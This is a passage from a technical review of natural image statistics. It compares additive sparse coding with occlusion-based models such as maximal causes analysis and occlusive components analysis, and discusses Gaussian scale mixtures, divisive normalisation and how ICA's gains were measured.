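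Adding another disc cannot change the average statistics of a scene that already has infinitely many. Zylberberg and colleagues equated the averages before and after and solved for the covariance $C(q)$ between pixels a distance $q$ apart. For discs of equal transparency whose diameters follow a power law $s^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 3, and distances much larger than the smallest disc,

$$C(q) \propto (1-\tau)\, q^{-(\alpha-3)}$$

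Transparency lowers the curve without changing its shape. In simulations with $\alpha = 3.2$, the fitted exponents were between −0.24 and −0.21 for transparencies from 0 to 0.75, close to the predicted −0.2. But if all discs are the same size, transparency changes the shape of the covariance. Someone could therefore detect occlusion from a power spectrum only if they already knew the distribution of object sizes. For the power-law sizes that suit natural scenes, the spectrum's shape does not indicate whether there is occlusion.

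Higher-order statistics do not automatically solve the problem. Zylberberg and colleagues also computed the average product of four pixel values, for points on a line and at the corners of a square, and found the same power law. Only the factor in front differs, and for discs of equal transparency it is $(1-\tau)^3$. Dividing by the square of $C(q)$, which removes the overall contrast, leaves a factor of $1-\tau$. At a transparency of 0.75, this ratio is a quarter of its value for opaque discs, which is consistent with their observation that such images begin to look like Gaussian noise. But the ratio also depends on the distribution of disc brightnesses, so it does not measure opacity directly.

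### Junctions and depth order

Occlusion leaves a clearer mark where two outlines meet. Behind an opaque surface the outline of the further object stops, and the two outlines form a T. If the surfaces added, both outlines would continue and form an X. Consider a block of four pixels in which the upper left pixel lies on both A and B, the upper right on A alone, the lower left on B alone and the lower right on the background. The diagonal Haar filter, one of the simple filters that Lee and colleagues used, computes

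$$c_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{upper left} - \text{upper right} - \text{lower left} + \text{lower right})$$

The diagonal filter adds the upper-left and lower-right values, subtracts the other two, and halves the result. For this block, its output is half the interaction term. With surface B in front, the upper row is 1 and 4, the lower row is 1 and 0, and the filter gives −2. If the surfaces added, the upper-left value would be 5 and the filter would give 0. A diagonal edge can also produce a nonzero output, so that output alone does not prove occlusion. However, a T-junction also produces a fixed relation between the outputs of different filters. Here the horizontal filter, which is half the difference between the upper and lower row sums, gives +2, the opposite of the diagonal filter's output.

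Lee and colleagues found that the joint histogram of these two filters has cusps at the values that T-junctions produce, both for photographs and for dead leaves images. A Gaussian model has only elliptical contours. Sums of a few transparent objects reproduced some of the corners, but the contours became rounder as more objects were added.

Pitkow (2010), in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, showed how to calculate such distributions without simulation. The calculation starts from the ways in which a chosen set of pixels can divide among surfaces. In the six-pixel image the division is $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4,5,6\}$. Once the division is known, pixels on different surfaces are independent, so the probability of the pixel values is a product with one factor per surface. To get the probability of a division $D$, Pitkow considers the nearest object and then whatever lies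 behind it, which is another dead leaves scene with the same statistics:

$$P(D) = \frac{1}{1-Q_0}\sum_{n} Q_n\, P(D \setminus n)$$

Here $Q_n$ is the probability that an object covers exactly the pixels in group $n$, $Q_0$ is the probability that it covers none of the chosen pixels, and $D \setminus n$ is the division with that group removed. For two pixels, the formula reduces to the one for $P_{\text{same}}$. Six pixels can be divided into groups in 203 ways and twelve in more than 4 million, so exact calculation is practical only for up to about a dozen pixels.

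Pitkow used this to study when two short edges belong to the same outline. Other researchers had measured this by hand-tracing objects in photographs of foliage. If any surface that touches both edges counts as a shared cause, the model favours a shared cause at every position and angle, because a common background can touch the edges of two separate objects. This disagrees with the measurements. Requiring the shared surface to lie in front, a condition that an additive model cannot express, brings the model into close agreement with the photographs.

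Even these successes don't show that occlusion is the physical cause. Pitkow notes that the cratered surface of the moon looks much like a dead leaves image, because each impact erases earlier ones. The statistics suggest that one cause determines what appears at each location, which is still incompatible with addition. Occlusion also doesn't explain all of the statistics, since photographs become roughly Gaussian when divided by local contrast, but dead leaves images do not.

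### Where addition does better

In some transparent scenes, light does add. Light reflected from a shop window adds to the light coming through it, so the reflection and the display behind the glass contribute independently to each pixel. X-ray images are additive after taking a logarithm, because each layer of tissue lets through a fraction of the beam and these fractions multiply. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated such images with discs that multiplied the brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 1, and again found a power-law spectrum.

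A shadow also multiplies brightness, so on a logarithmic scale a dictionary can represent it with one atom regardless of the surface beneath it. The logarithmic scale helps only with the lighting. *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* describes artificial images made by multiplying a dead leaves pattern of reflectances by a blurred dead leaves pattern of illumination. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, but the discs within the reflectance pattern still hide one another.

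Small patches are also easier, in their case because they contain few boundaries. Pitkow finds that when the largest distance between the pixels, $u$, is much smaller than the smallest object size, $r$, the probability of seeing $n$ surfaces is proportional to $(u/r)^{n-1}$. If $u/r$ is 0.1, the probability of an edge is on the order of 10% and that of a T-junction on the order of 1%. An additive model can represent a patch with a single edge exactly, as a uniform atom plus a step-shaped atom, each with its own coefficient.

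Mumford and Gidas report that about 65% of the 3×3-pixel blocks in 80 photographs were nearly uniform, and another 20% had roughly two grey levels. A dictionary of uniform patches and edges could therefore describe most of these blocks well. Related counts they describe did not change when the photographs were averaged down to half their resolution, as scale invariance predicts. This implies that a patch is easy to describe because it has few pixels, not because it covers a small area of the scene. The 16×16 patches common in sparse coding have about 28 times as many pixels as these blocks, and more room for junctions.

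## Image models that replace the sum with occlusion

An additive dictionary represents occlusion by storing extra atoms for the fragments and overlaps it creates. A modeller can instead keep one atom per surface and change the rule that combines them. In maximal causes analysis (MCA), the active atom with the largest value at a pixel determines that pixel's value. In occlusive components analysis, the nearest surface determines it, which requires a mask for every surface and a depth order for every image.

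### The maximum rule

Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction*, introduced MCA. Its coefficients are binary, so an atom is either present in a patch or absent. Each $s_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. In the version that Bornschein and colleagues use, the value of pixel $p$ is

$$x_p = a_{kp} + \varepsilon_p, \qquad k = \arg\max_{i:\, s_i = 1} |a_{ip}|$$

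$a_{ip}$ is the value of atom $i$ at pixel $p$, and $\varepsilon_p$ is Gaussian noise. A linear model with the same binary coefficients would have $x_p = \sum_i s_i a_{ip} + \varepsilon_p$. The rule compares magnitudes, so it treats positive and negative values alike. Earlier versions of MCA took the maximum of nonnegative values.

Since a binary coefficient cannot scale an atom, the brightness has to be part of the atom. For the six-pixel strip of the previous section, the atoms are $(4,4,4,4,0,0)$ for surface A and $(0,0,1,1,1,1)$ for surface B. The maximum rule gives $(4,4,4,4,1,1)$, which is correct if A is in front. If B is in front, the camera records $(4,4,1,1,1,1)$, so the rule is off by 3 at two pixels, a squared error of 18. The sum has a squared error of 32 when B is in front and 2 when A is. The maximum rule has no depth variable, so it always assigns the overlap to the brighter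 surface and is wrong when the nearer surface is darker.

With values of opposite sign, the maximum can do worse than the sum. Suppose a surface of value −1 covers one of value 4. The maximum rule gives 4, which is off by 5, and the sum gives 3, which is off by 4. If surfaces with values $a$ and $b$ are equally likely to be in front, the average squared error at a pixel they share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2 \ \text{ for the maximum}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2) \ \text{ for the sum}$$

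The maximum is therefore better on average when the two values have the same sign and worse when they have opposite signs.

Researchers usually apply MCA to filtered patches, where the inside of a uniform surface is close to zero and mainly the edges remain. Subtracting each pixel of the strip from the next one is a simple substitute for such a filter. Surface A alone then gives $(0,0,0,-4,0)$, B alone gives $(0,1,0,0,0)$, and the image with B in front gives $(0,-3,0,0,0)$. The sum and the maximum both predict $(0,1,0,-4,0)$, which still contains the edge of A that B hides. The two rules differ only where both atoms are nonzero, so in filtered images they differ mainly where edges cross or run close together. Leaving out a hidden edge still requires separate atoms for the visible pieces.

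Crossings are common enough for the choice between the sum and the maximum to matter. Bornschein and colleagues start with a photograph of two crossing branches, separate the branches by hand, filter them, and recombine them using each rule. The sum produces strong interference at the crossing, while the maximum comes closer to the filtered photograph.

### Truncated expectation maximisation

The standard method for learning the atoms of such a model is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates the probability of each combination of active atoms in each patch, given the current atoms. The maximisation step then updates the atoms, the noise level and $\pi$ to fit the patches, weighting each combination by its probability.

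With $m$ atoms there are $2^m$ combinations, so each additional atom doubles the work. For 400 atoms there are about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. Although the prior treats the atoms as independent, they can't be inferred separately, because once the patch is known they are competing explanations of the same pixels. A linear model with binary coefficients has the same difficulty. Standard sparse coding avoids it by finding one best set of continuous coefficients for each patch instead of averaging over all possible sets.

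In *The Maximal Causes of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (2010), Puertas, Bornschein and Lücke made MCA practical for image patches. The unrestricted model had previously handled at most 20 atoms. Their method, truncated EM, replaces the sum over all combinations of atoms with a sum over a small set that should hold most of the probability. For each patch, they scored all 400 atoms, kept the best 12, and considered every combination of up to four of these, plus each of the 400 atoms on its own, for a total of 1,182 combinations.

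Under the maximum rule with nonnegative values, other atoms can raise a pixel above an atom's own value but can never lower it below that value. An atom's score should therefore fall only where the patch is darker than the atom, so Puertas and colleagues compare the patch with $\max(x_p, a_{ip})$ instead of with $a_{ip}$. The result is proportional to an upper bound on the probability that the atom is active, so dropping an atom with a very low score is safe, but only if the maximum rule holds. In the six-pixel image with B in front, the hidden part of A is brighter than the recorded pixels, and this lowers A's score although A is present.

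Some patches contain more than four causes, and the truncated sum describes them badly. The algorithm estimates from $\pi$ how many such patches to expect and leaves that many of the worst-explained patches out of the update. At the sparsity Puertas and colleagues eventually inferred, it leaves out about 3% of the patches.

Under the maximum rule, the maximisation step sets an atom's new value at a pixel to roughly the average of that pixel over the patches in which the atom had the largest value there, whereas under the linear rule all active atoms jointly account for the pixel. Bornschein and colleagues found that an atom's smallest values therefore depend on very few patches and fluctuate between iterations, so they slowed the updates where there was little data.

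Puertas and colleagues tested the algorithm on 150,000 artificial patches made by combining 400 Gabor functions (striped patterns that fade towards the edges) under the maximum rule. With 300 atoms, it recovered the distribution of shapes well, though usually up to 5% or 10% of the atoms were outliers, such as fragments or mixtures of two Gabors. It also estimated an average of 2.62 active atoms per patch instead of the true 2, presumably because it had fewer atoms than the generator. Like Olshausen and Field's test on artificial images, this confirms that the method works when the images fit its model.

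### Edges without addition

Puertas and colleagues then trained the model on 200,000 patches of 26×26 pixels from nature photographs. They applied a centre-surround filter, which subtracts a broad local average from a narrow one, and stored the positive and negative parts separately so that all values were nonnegative. The model learned Gabor-like atoms at many positions, angles and widths. Edge-like atoms had been a large part of the evidence for the linear model, but they also emerge in this model, which does not sum its atoms, so they do not help to decide between the two rules.

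The model also learned many globular atoms, round spots with little or no preferred orientation, which linear models had rarely produced. It learned them with 800 atoms and even with 200, which is fewer than a third of the number of pixels. Puertas and colleagues report that others had argued from linear models that round atoms appear only when there are very many atoms relative to the size of the input.

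Binary coefficients are a serious limitation for photographs, since the same branch at half the contrast requires another atom. Shelton, Sterne and colleagues (2012) removed it by combining the maximum rule with a spike-and-slab prior, under which a coefficient is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise takes a value from a continuous range (the slab). Shelton and four co-authors extended the approach in *Nonlinear Spike-and-slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* (2015). Hocke, Barth and Martinetz also built algorithms that approximate images and learn atoms under the maximum rule.

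### Masks and depth order

The maximum rule cannot represent a black surface in front of a bright one, whatever the coefficients. The black surface has the value 0, which is never the maximum where the two overlap, so the result is the same as if the black surface were absent. A model needs to record a surface's location separately from its brightness.

Lücke, Turner, Sahani and Henniges took this step in *Occlusive Components Analysis* (2009). Each cause $i$ has a mask $m_i$, which marks the pixels it covers, and an appearance $w_i$, which gives its values there. Each image also has a depth order, so that surface $i$ lies at depth $t_i$. With masks of 0 and 1, the rule is

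$$x_p = w_{kp} + \varepsilon_p, \qquad k = \arg\min_{i:\, s_i = 1,\; m_{ip} = 1} t_i$$

This is the previous section's rule for photographs, with added noise and a variable for whether each surface is present. It gets both versions of the six-pixel strip right, and a black surface now hides what is behind it.

The depth order makes inference harder still, because $k$ active surfaces can lie in $k!$ orders. Ten possible surfaces give 1,024 combinations, or nearly 9.9 million if order counts. Truncation helps here too. If at most four of 12 candidates can be active, there are 794 combinations, or 13,345 if order counts. Henniges, Turner and colleagues developed the truncated approach in *Efficient Occlusive Components Analysis* (2014).

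*Component Extraction Algorithms*, Universität Oldenburg's summary of the work of Lücke's group, assigns the maximum rule to low-level vision and true occlusion to mid-level vision. Bornschein and colleagues explain the division by component size, since explicit depth is probably more relevant for objects and their parts than for short pieces of edge.

Dai, Exarchakis and Lücke, in *What Are the Invariant Occlusive Components of Image Patches?* (2013), keep the masks but drop the depth order. Each component also has a position, so the model can place the same mask and appearance anywhere in the patch. This removes one cause of extra atoms in the additive model, where moving surface B by one pixel required a new fragment of A. If $\alpha_{ip}$ is the mask value of component $i$ at pixel $p$ after shifting it into place, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant for the background, the pixel belongs to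 component $i$ with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_{ip}}{\alpha_0 + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \alpha_{jp}}$$

Dai and colleagues describe this as an approximation to averaging over depth orders and transparency. Only one component sets each pixel, but the model assigns each pixel separately. Suppose A and B have equal masks on their overlap and the background constant is negligible. The model then gives pixels 3 and 4 of the strip the values $(4,4)$, $(1,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ with equal probability. Only the first two are possible with solid surfaces. The approximation is less harmful when the model is used to interpret an image, because a recorded value of 1 is strong evidence that the pixel belongs to B.

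Their experiments support this for simple images. They made 1,000 images of 4×4 pixels from eight bars, each with its own brightness, and gave every image a new depth order. The algorithm recovered all eight bars in 11 of 20 runs and usually seven in the others. When it succeeded, it also identified the bar responsible for each pixel. It then learned 100 components from 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 16×16 pixels. The components' masks were compact, but their appearances had positive and negative values across the whole patch, and only the product of mask and appearance looked like a Gabor function. The depth order was known only for the bars, so the results on photographs can't confirm that the components correspond to real surfaces.

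Le Roux, Heess and colleagues use a masked restricted Boltzmann machine in *Learning a Generative Model of Images by Factoring Appearance and Shape* (2011). A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that learns a probability distribution over patterns. Their model has one such network for the shapes of regions and others for their appearance, so the same shape can have different appearances.

The more recent image-restoration networks in *VibrantLeaves* (2025) can do without an explicit rule of this kind, since their training images already contain occlusion.

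### A sum and a maximum on the same patches

MCA differs from standard sparse coding in both its combination rule and its binary coefficients, and either could explain its round atoms. To separate the two effects, Bornschein and colleagues trained a linear model called binary sparse coding, which has the same binary coefficients, Gaussian noise and truncated EM as MCA and differs only in adding the atoms. Both models learn their sparsity and noise level from the data. For reference, they also trained standard sparse coding, which has continuous coefficients and a Laplacian prior, using public software with its usual settings.

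Bornschein and colleagues took the patches from a public collection of natural photographs. For all three models, they passed the patches through the same centre-surround filter, which imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. They then scaled the values to lie between −10 and 10. They varied the number of atoms to see whether the degree of overcompleteness mattered, and repeated each run of the two binary models five times.

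To compare the atoms with cells, they estimated each atom's receptive field, the pattern of light to which the corresponding cell would respond, by passing the atom through the centre-surround filter again. They fitted each field with a Gabor function and with a difference of Gaussians, which is a round or oval spot with a surround of opposite sign. A field counted as globular if the difference of Gaussians fitted better and its longer axis was less than twice the shorter one.

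All the models learned many Gabor-like fields. Standard sparse coding learned the smallest share of globular fields, and this share stayed low even though it tended to grow with the number of atoms. Binary sparse coding learned a larger share, and MCA learned by far the largest, which depended little on the number of atoms. Binary coefficients therefore explain part of the difference between standard sparse coding and MCA, and the maximum rule explains a larger part.

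With large dictionaries, MCA's codes were also sparser, averaging four to five active atoms per patch, compared with seven to eight for its linear counterpart. In both models, the number fell as the dictionary grew. These figures are meaningful only as a comparison between the two models, since Puertas and colleagues had inferred 1.63 active atoms for MCA with a different version of the model and different preprocessing.

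MCA's code is sparser but also seems less accurate than that of its linear twin, so the sparsity alone does not show that the maximum describes images better. Bornschein and colleagues give reconstructions of four example patches, and MCA had the larger error on every one. Its normalised errors were 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the linear twin and 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding, which can adjust its coefficients freely. These errors are for the single most probable code for each patch, and four patches are too few for a firm conclusion. MCA's code does seem easier to interpret, because the atoms it selected in these examples usually matched visible edges, corners and branch ends, whereas the linear models combined atoms that corresponded less closely to anything in the patch.

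### The dispute over globular fields

Globular fields matter because physiologists have found them in animals. In older experiments, they probed simple cells mostly with oriented bars and gratings, which make it easy to miss a cell with no preferred orientation. Later, they used reverse correlation, in which they showed the animal many varied stimuli and worked out which patterns preceded a cell's responses. They found substantial shares of globular fields in macaques, ferrets and mice. Bornschein and colleagues report that these shares tended to be lower than MCA's but much higher than those of the linear models, and they consider MCA the better match.

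The measured shares are uncertain. For macaques, Bornschein and colleagues applied their own classification to 250 recorded fields and found a relatively large number ambiguous. They counted half of the ambiguous fields as globular and set the error bars by counting all or none of them. For ferrets and mice they used the published counts. The mouse figure is the share of cells whose field has a single region, which is close to their definition of globular but not identical.

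Their explanation for the effect is that addition can build a spot out of stripes. On a block of 3×3 pixels, take a vertical stripe whose rows are all $(-1,2,-1)$ and a horizontal stripe whose columns are all $(-1,2,-1)$. Their sum and their maximum by magnitude are

$$\text{sum: } \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{maximum: } \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

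The sum of the two stripes is a spot with a dark surround. With continuous coefficients, a linear model can halve this sum to a peak of 2, the same as that of either stripe, so a separate spot atom adds little. With binary coefficients the peak stays at 4, too strong for a typical spot in the data, so a spot atom is more useful. The maximum of the two stripes is a cross with no peak, so MCA has to learn spots explicitly. This fits the order of the three models and explains why the linear ones need more active atoms.

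But globular fields are not unique to models with occlusion. By the same reasoning, anything that discourages combining two stripes should favour a spot atom, and a strong sparsity requirement does this. Linear models can produce large numbers of globular fields under some conditions. Bornschein and colleagues discuss one linear model with an unusual prior, whose designers chose the sparsity level that made its fields most similar to recorded ones. Another, by Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), produces globular fields at particular combinations of sparsity and overcompleteness.

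Bornschein and colleagues reply that both linear models had their sparsity set by hand, probably not at the level that best fits the data. The linear version of their model infers its sparsity and still produces few globular fields. When they fixed both binary models at the same sparsity, MCA again had a much higher share of globular fields, so its sparser code can't be the whole explanation. The ranking of the models also stayed the same when they replaced the centre-surround filter with whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels, and when they gave the positive and negative parts of the filtered image separate inputs. The exact percentages do depend on the preprocessing, since whitening lowered MCA's share.

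These controls are good evidence that the maximum rule produces globular fields without special tuning, but weaker evidence that the cortex takes account of occlusion. A brain may keep its code sparser than image statistics require, for example to save energy, and a linear code under that constraint could also have globular fields. The maximum rule is also only a rough approximation of occlusion, particularly in filtered images, where it keeps edges that a nearer surface would hide.

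Other properties of the fields do little to show which binary model better matches the macaque recordings. Excluding globular fields, the Gabor-like fields vary widely in width and length in both models and overlap considerably with the recorded ones. The average shape in MCA is closer to the recorded average, but Bornschein and colleagues consider this comparison less informative than the share of globular fields.

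As a more direct test, they propose recording from several simple cells that respond to the same place in the visual field while showing the animal two lines, first separately and then crossed. The linear model predicts a larger difference between the response to the crossing and the responses to the single lines than the occlusion model does, because it can add and subtract atoms that match neither line. Coefficients also compete in linear sparse coding, so both models predict some difference, and the experiment would have to measure its size.

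## Shared contrast and the dependence left between image coefficients

Occlusion models change the rule for combining atoms. Other researchers kept the sum and tested whether its coefficients are independent. In photographs they are not, even after the best linear transform. The coefficients are then uncorrelated, but large ones, positive or negative, tend to occur in the same places.

### The bow-tie plot

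In *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) passed a photograph through two filters, one tuned to vertical edges and the other to diagonal edges a few pixels away. For each value of the diagonal filter's output, they drew a histogram of the vertical filter's outputs at the same positions. If the two outputs were independent, all the histograms would be identical.

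Every histogram had a mean of about zero, so the diagonal filter's output did not predict the sign of the vertical filter's. But the histograms were narrow when the diagonal output was near zero and wide when it was large, whether positive or negative. Side by side, they form a shape that *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization* (Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) calls a "bowtie".

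Schwartz and Simoncelli found the same dependence with perpendicular filters, non-overlapping filters and filters optimised for independence. It was negligible for white noise, so it comes from the photographs, not the filters. It was strongest for filters close together in position, angle and scale.

Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli attribute the remaining dependence between coefficients to shared contrast. An edge excites filters of several angles and scales at the same place. Its exact position and angle determine the signs and relative sizes of their outputs, but doubling its contrast doubles every output. So when one output is large in magnitude, others nearby tend to be large too.

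### A multiplier that coefficients share

A Gaussian scale mixture puts this explanation into a formula. As Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky (2000), in *Random cascades on wavelet trees*, define it,

$$s = \sqrt{z}\,u$$

Here $s$ is the vector of coefficients in one neighbourhood and $u$ is a vector of Gaussian random numbers. The multiplier $z$ is a single positive random number, independent of $u$, that scales the whole neighbourhood.

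Suppose $z$ is 1 or 9 with equal probability, and for now let each entry of $u$ independently be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A pair of coefficients is then $(\pm1,\pm1)$ at low contrast and $(\pm3,\pm3)$ at high contrast. Their product is ±1 at low contrast and ±9 at high contrast, with either sign equally likely, so it averages zero and the coefficients are uncorrelated. But their squares are either both 1 or both 9, so each square determines the other.

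More generally, if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1,

$$E[s_1 s_2] = E[z]\,E[u_1]\,E[u_2] = 0$$

$$\mathrm{cov}(s_1^2, s_2^2) = E[z^2] - E[z]^2 = \mathrm{var}(z)$$

The squares correlate whenever the multiplier varies. In the example, $\mathrm{var}(z)$ is 41 − 25 = 16. With Gaussian $u$, each square also has independent variation of its own, which lowers their correlation from 1 to 0.16.

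Shared contrast also produces the bow-tie, because the variance of $s_2$ for a given $s_1$ is the expected value of $z$ for that $s_1$. With Gaussian $u$, observing $s_1 = 0$ makes low contrast three times as likely as high contrast, so the expected $z$ is 3. Observing $s_1 = 3$ or $-3$ raises the probability of high contrast to 95% and the expected $z$ to 8.6. The standard deviation of $s_2$ therefore grows from 1.7 at $s_1 = 0$ to 2.9 at $s_1 = \pm 3$, while its mean stays at zero.

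The same multiplier produces heavy tails. The kurtosis of a coefficient, which is its average fourth power divided by the square of its average square, is 3 for a Gaussian and 4.9 in this example. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999) report in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* that scale mixtures accurately describe both the heavy tails of single coefficients and the dependence between them. A Laplacian prior on independent coefficients explains the heavy tails as sparseness, meaning that each cause is usually absent, but contrast that varies from place to place can also produce them.

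Contrast varies within a photograph, so a single multiplier can't describe the whole image. Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky arrange the coefficients in a tree from coarse to fine scales and let each multiplier depend on the one above it. *Modeling Multiscale Subbands of Photographic Images with Fields of Gaussian Scale Mixtures* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) uses a random field of multipliers. *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images* (Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan) infers which coefficients share a multiplier. A related approach pools coefficients into subspaces.

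None of this requires the atoms to stop adding. For a given multiplier, the patch $x$ is still the usual sum over atoms $a_i$:

$$x = \sum_i a_i s_i = \sqrt{z}\sum_i a_i u_i$$

Only the independence of the coefficients has to fail. But if we count contrast as a separate cause, additivity fails too, because contrast multiplies the other causes. Taking the logarithm of brightness removes the interaction between illumination and reflectance, but not the one between contrast and the other causes. After that step, uniformly brighter light adds a constant to the patch, but a patch of tree bark still varies more than a patch of clear sky.

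### Divisive normalisation

If the multiplier were known, dividing the coefficients by $\sqrt{z}$ would leave $u$, whose entries are independent. Divisive normalisation approximates this by estimating the local contrast from neighbouring filters. Schwartz and Simoncelli model the variance of a filter output $L_i$, given its neighbours $L_j$, as a constant plus a weighted sum of their squares, and divide by it:

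$$R_i = \frac{L_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j w_{ji} L_j^2}$$

With one neighbour, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $w = 1$, the average of $L_i^2$ is 1 when the neighbour's output is 0, and 10 when it is 3. After the division, both averages are 1. Schwartz and Simoncelli chose the weights that best predicted the variance across ten photographs, and normalising with those weights made the spread roughly constant. Wainwright and Simoncelli also show that a normalisation procedure can make the coefficients Gaussian, but for dead leaves images, dividing by local contrast does not make them Gaussian.

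Physiologists had already used divisive normalisation to describe neurons in the visual cortex, whose response to one striped pattern falls when another pattern overlaps it. Earlier models weighted all neurons equally in the divisor. Schwartz and Simoncelli instead derived the weights from photographs, and these weights also reproduce the stronger suppression that occurs when stripes surrounding a neuron's receptive field are parallel, rather than perpendicular, to the central stripes. Edges tend to continue along smooth contours, so neighbouring filters with the same orientation depend more on each other and get larger weights. The comparison is qualitative and uses typical cells, and Schwartz and Simoncelli adjusted $\sigma$ to match each cell's sensitivity.

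### The gain from oriented atoms

In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured how much the choice of atoms matters when so much dependence remains. They studied independent component analysis (ICA), which finds the linear transform whose outputs are as independent as possible. It uses the additive model with independent coefficients, no noise, and as many atoms as dimensions. On photographs, it learns oriented atoms much like those of sparse coding.

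Eichhorn and colleagues chose the dataset on which an earlier group had reported the largest advantage for ICA. It contains photographs of natural scenes and greenhouses around Bristol, from which they drew about 40,000 patches of 7×7 pixels. Each patch has 147 values in colour or 49 in grey. The values were logarithms of brightness, and they separated out each patch's average before applying the transforms. They repeated everything on ten independently drawn training and test sets.

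Every linear transform that removes correlations can be built by finding the principal components, rescaling them to equal variance (whitening), rotating the result, and optionally rescaling again. Eichhorn and colleagues compared four choices of rotation. No rotation gives principal components analysis (PCA), symmetric whitening gives round spots with a surround of opposite sign, a random rotation gives atoms with no regular structure, and the ICA rotation gives oriented edges.

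Their measure of dependence was the multi-information,

$$I = \sum_i h(s_i) - h(s)$$

where $h(s_i)$ is the entropy of one coefficient and $h(s)$ that of all of them together. It is zero only if the coefficients are independent. Compared with raw pixels, random whitening reduced it by 4.07 bits per component for colour patches and 3.13 for grey ones. ICA reduced it by a further 0.13 and 0.08 bits, and PCA by 0.06 and 0.04. The advantage of oriented atoms over random ones was therefore 3.2% of ICA's total reduction for colour and 2.4% for grey, and it stayed near 3% for larger patches.

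The remaining dependence may still be large. To show how much ICA misses, Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a spherically symmetric model, in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on the length of its vector, roughly its overall contrast. A Gaussian scale mixture is one such model if it has one multiplier per patch and the entries in $u$ are uncorrelated with equal variance. Rotating the data doesn't change its probability under these models, so the shape of the atoms doesn't affect the fit.

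They compared the models by average log-loss on new patches. The difference in log-loss between two models is the difference in the number of bits needed to encode the patches at fine precision. The table shows how many bits per component each model saved relative to random whitening.

| Model | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| PCA | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| ICA | 0.164 | 0.088 |
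| Spherical model | 0.276 | 0.287 |

The spherical model's gain was 1.7 times that of ICA for colour patches and 3.3 times for grey patches. In a preprint of the study, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) count 10,440 free parameters in the ICA model for colour patches after whitening, and two in the spherical model.

A shuffling test shows that the ICA coefficients are dependent. Eichhorn and colleagues permuted each coefficient separately across patches, which preserves its histogram but removes its dependence on the others. They then computed the outputs of randomly rotated filters. Each output is a weighted sum of many ICA coefficients, so it should be nearly Gaussian if the coefficients are independent. After shuffling, the output's entropy was within about 0.001 bits of a Gaussian's, but for the real patches the difference was about 0.1 bits.

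The scale mixture predicts this result. Adding 100 coefficients that share the multiplier from the earlier example leaves the kurtosis at 4.9, because the sum is still a Gaussian number times $\sqrt{z}$. If each coefficient had its own independent multiplier, the kurtosis of the sum would fall to 3.02.

The outputs of random filters also had an almost exactly Laplacian distribution, which is what the usual sparse coding prior assumes. Although ICA's coefficients were more sharply peaked, heavy-tailed coefficients alone are not evidence that a dictionary has found the causes of an image.

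### Coding with limited precision

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested the transforms as codes. They rounded each coefficient to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, counted the bits needed to store the result, and measured the squared pixel error after inverting the transform. PCA with perpendicular atoms of equal length did best. For the same error, it needed up to 1 bit less per component than ICA, even when the ICA atoms also had equal length.

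Rounding replaces every point in a small cell with the cell's centre, and the cell's sides are parallel to the atoms. Perpendicular atoms of equal length give cubic cells. ICA's atoms are not perpendicular, so its cells are slanted and their points lie further from the centre on average. In a two-dimensional illustration with the same number of bits, slanting the cells raised the total error from 0.42 to 0.99. ICA's small saving in entropy can't make up for such a large increase in error.

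This test is less damaging to sparse coding than to ICA, because the test computes every coefficient with a fixed linear transform. Sparse coding instead selects a few atoms for each patch, so each coefficient depends on which other atoms are available. The log-loss comparison is limited in a similar way because it leaves out Olshausen and Field's model, which allows more atoms than pixels and includes noise. Eichhorn and colleagues expected that model to fit at least as well as the spherical model, but nobody had made the comparison.

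Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage were much larger. Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski reported over 100% for colour and about 20% for grey images from the same data. Eichhorn and colleagues couldn't reproduce these figures or identify the cause of the discrepancy, because the earlier estimation procedure was unclear. Lewicki and Olshausen found a 15–20% improvement over traditional bases, but they filtered their images first, which removed many of the correlations that PCA would otherwise have removed. The newer figures are more trustworthy because Eichhorn and colleagues published their code and data and checked their estimators on artificial data.

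### Fit and usefulness

The linear model's atoms can therefore look right even when its assumption of independent coefficients fits photographs poorly. Edge-like atoms are still a real finding, because ICA reduces dependence more than any other rotation tested. But the improvement is small, and a model that makes no use of edges fits better.

One can reply that the spherical model fits the probability distribution well but is nearly useless for describing an image. It measures only the length of a whitened patch, so it gives a patch containing an edge the same probability as a patch of noise with the same length. An oriented atom can indicate where an edge is and which way it runs. Eichhorn and colleagues accept part of this argument, since higher-order correlations that amount to few bits may still be critical to an image's content, as they are in textures.

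They doubt that it rescues ICA, however. Patches sampled from the ICA model looked no more like photographs than patches sampled with random atoms, and their unfinished experiments on telling apart textures generated by ICA and PCA had found no significant difference. This is good evidence against ICA as a generator of images, but weaker evidence against its atoms. Sampling from ICA draws the coefficients independently, so even good atoms would not line up into long contours.

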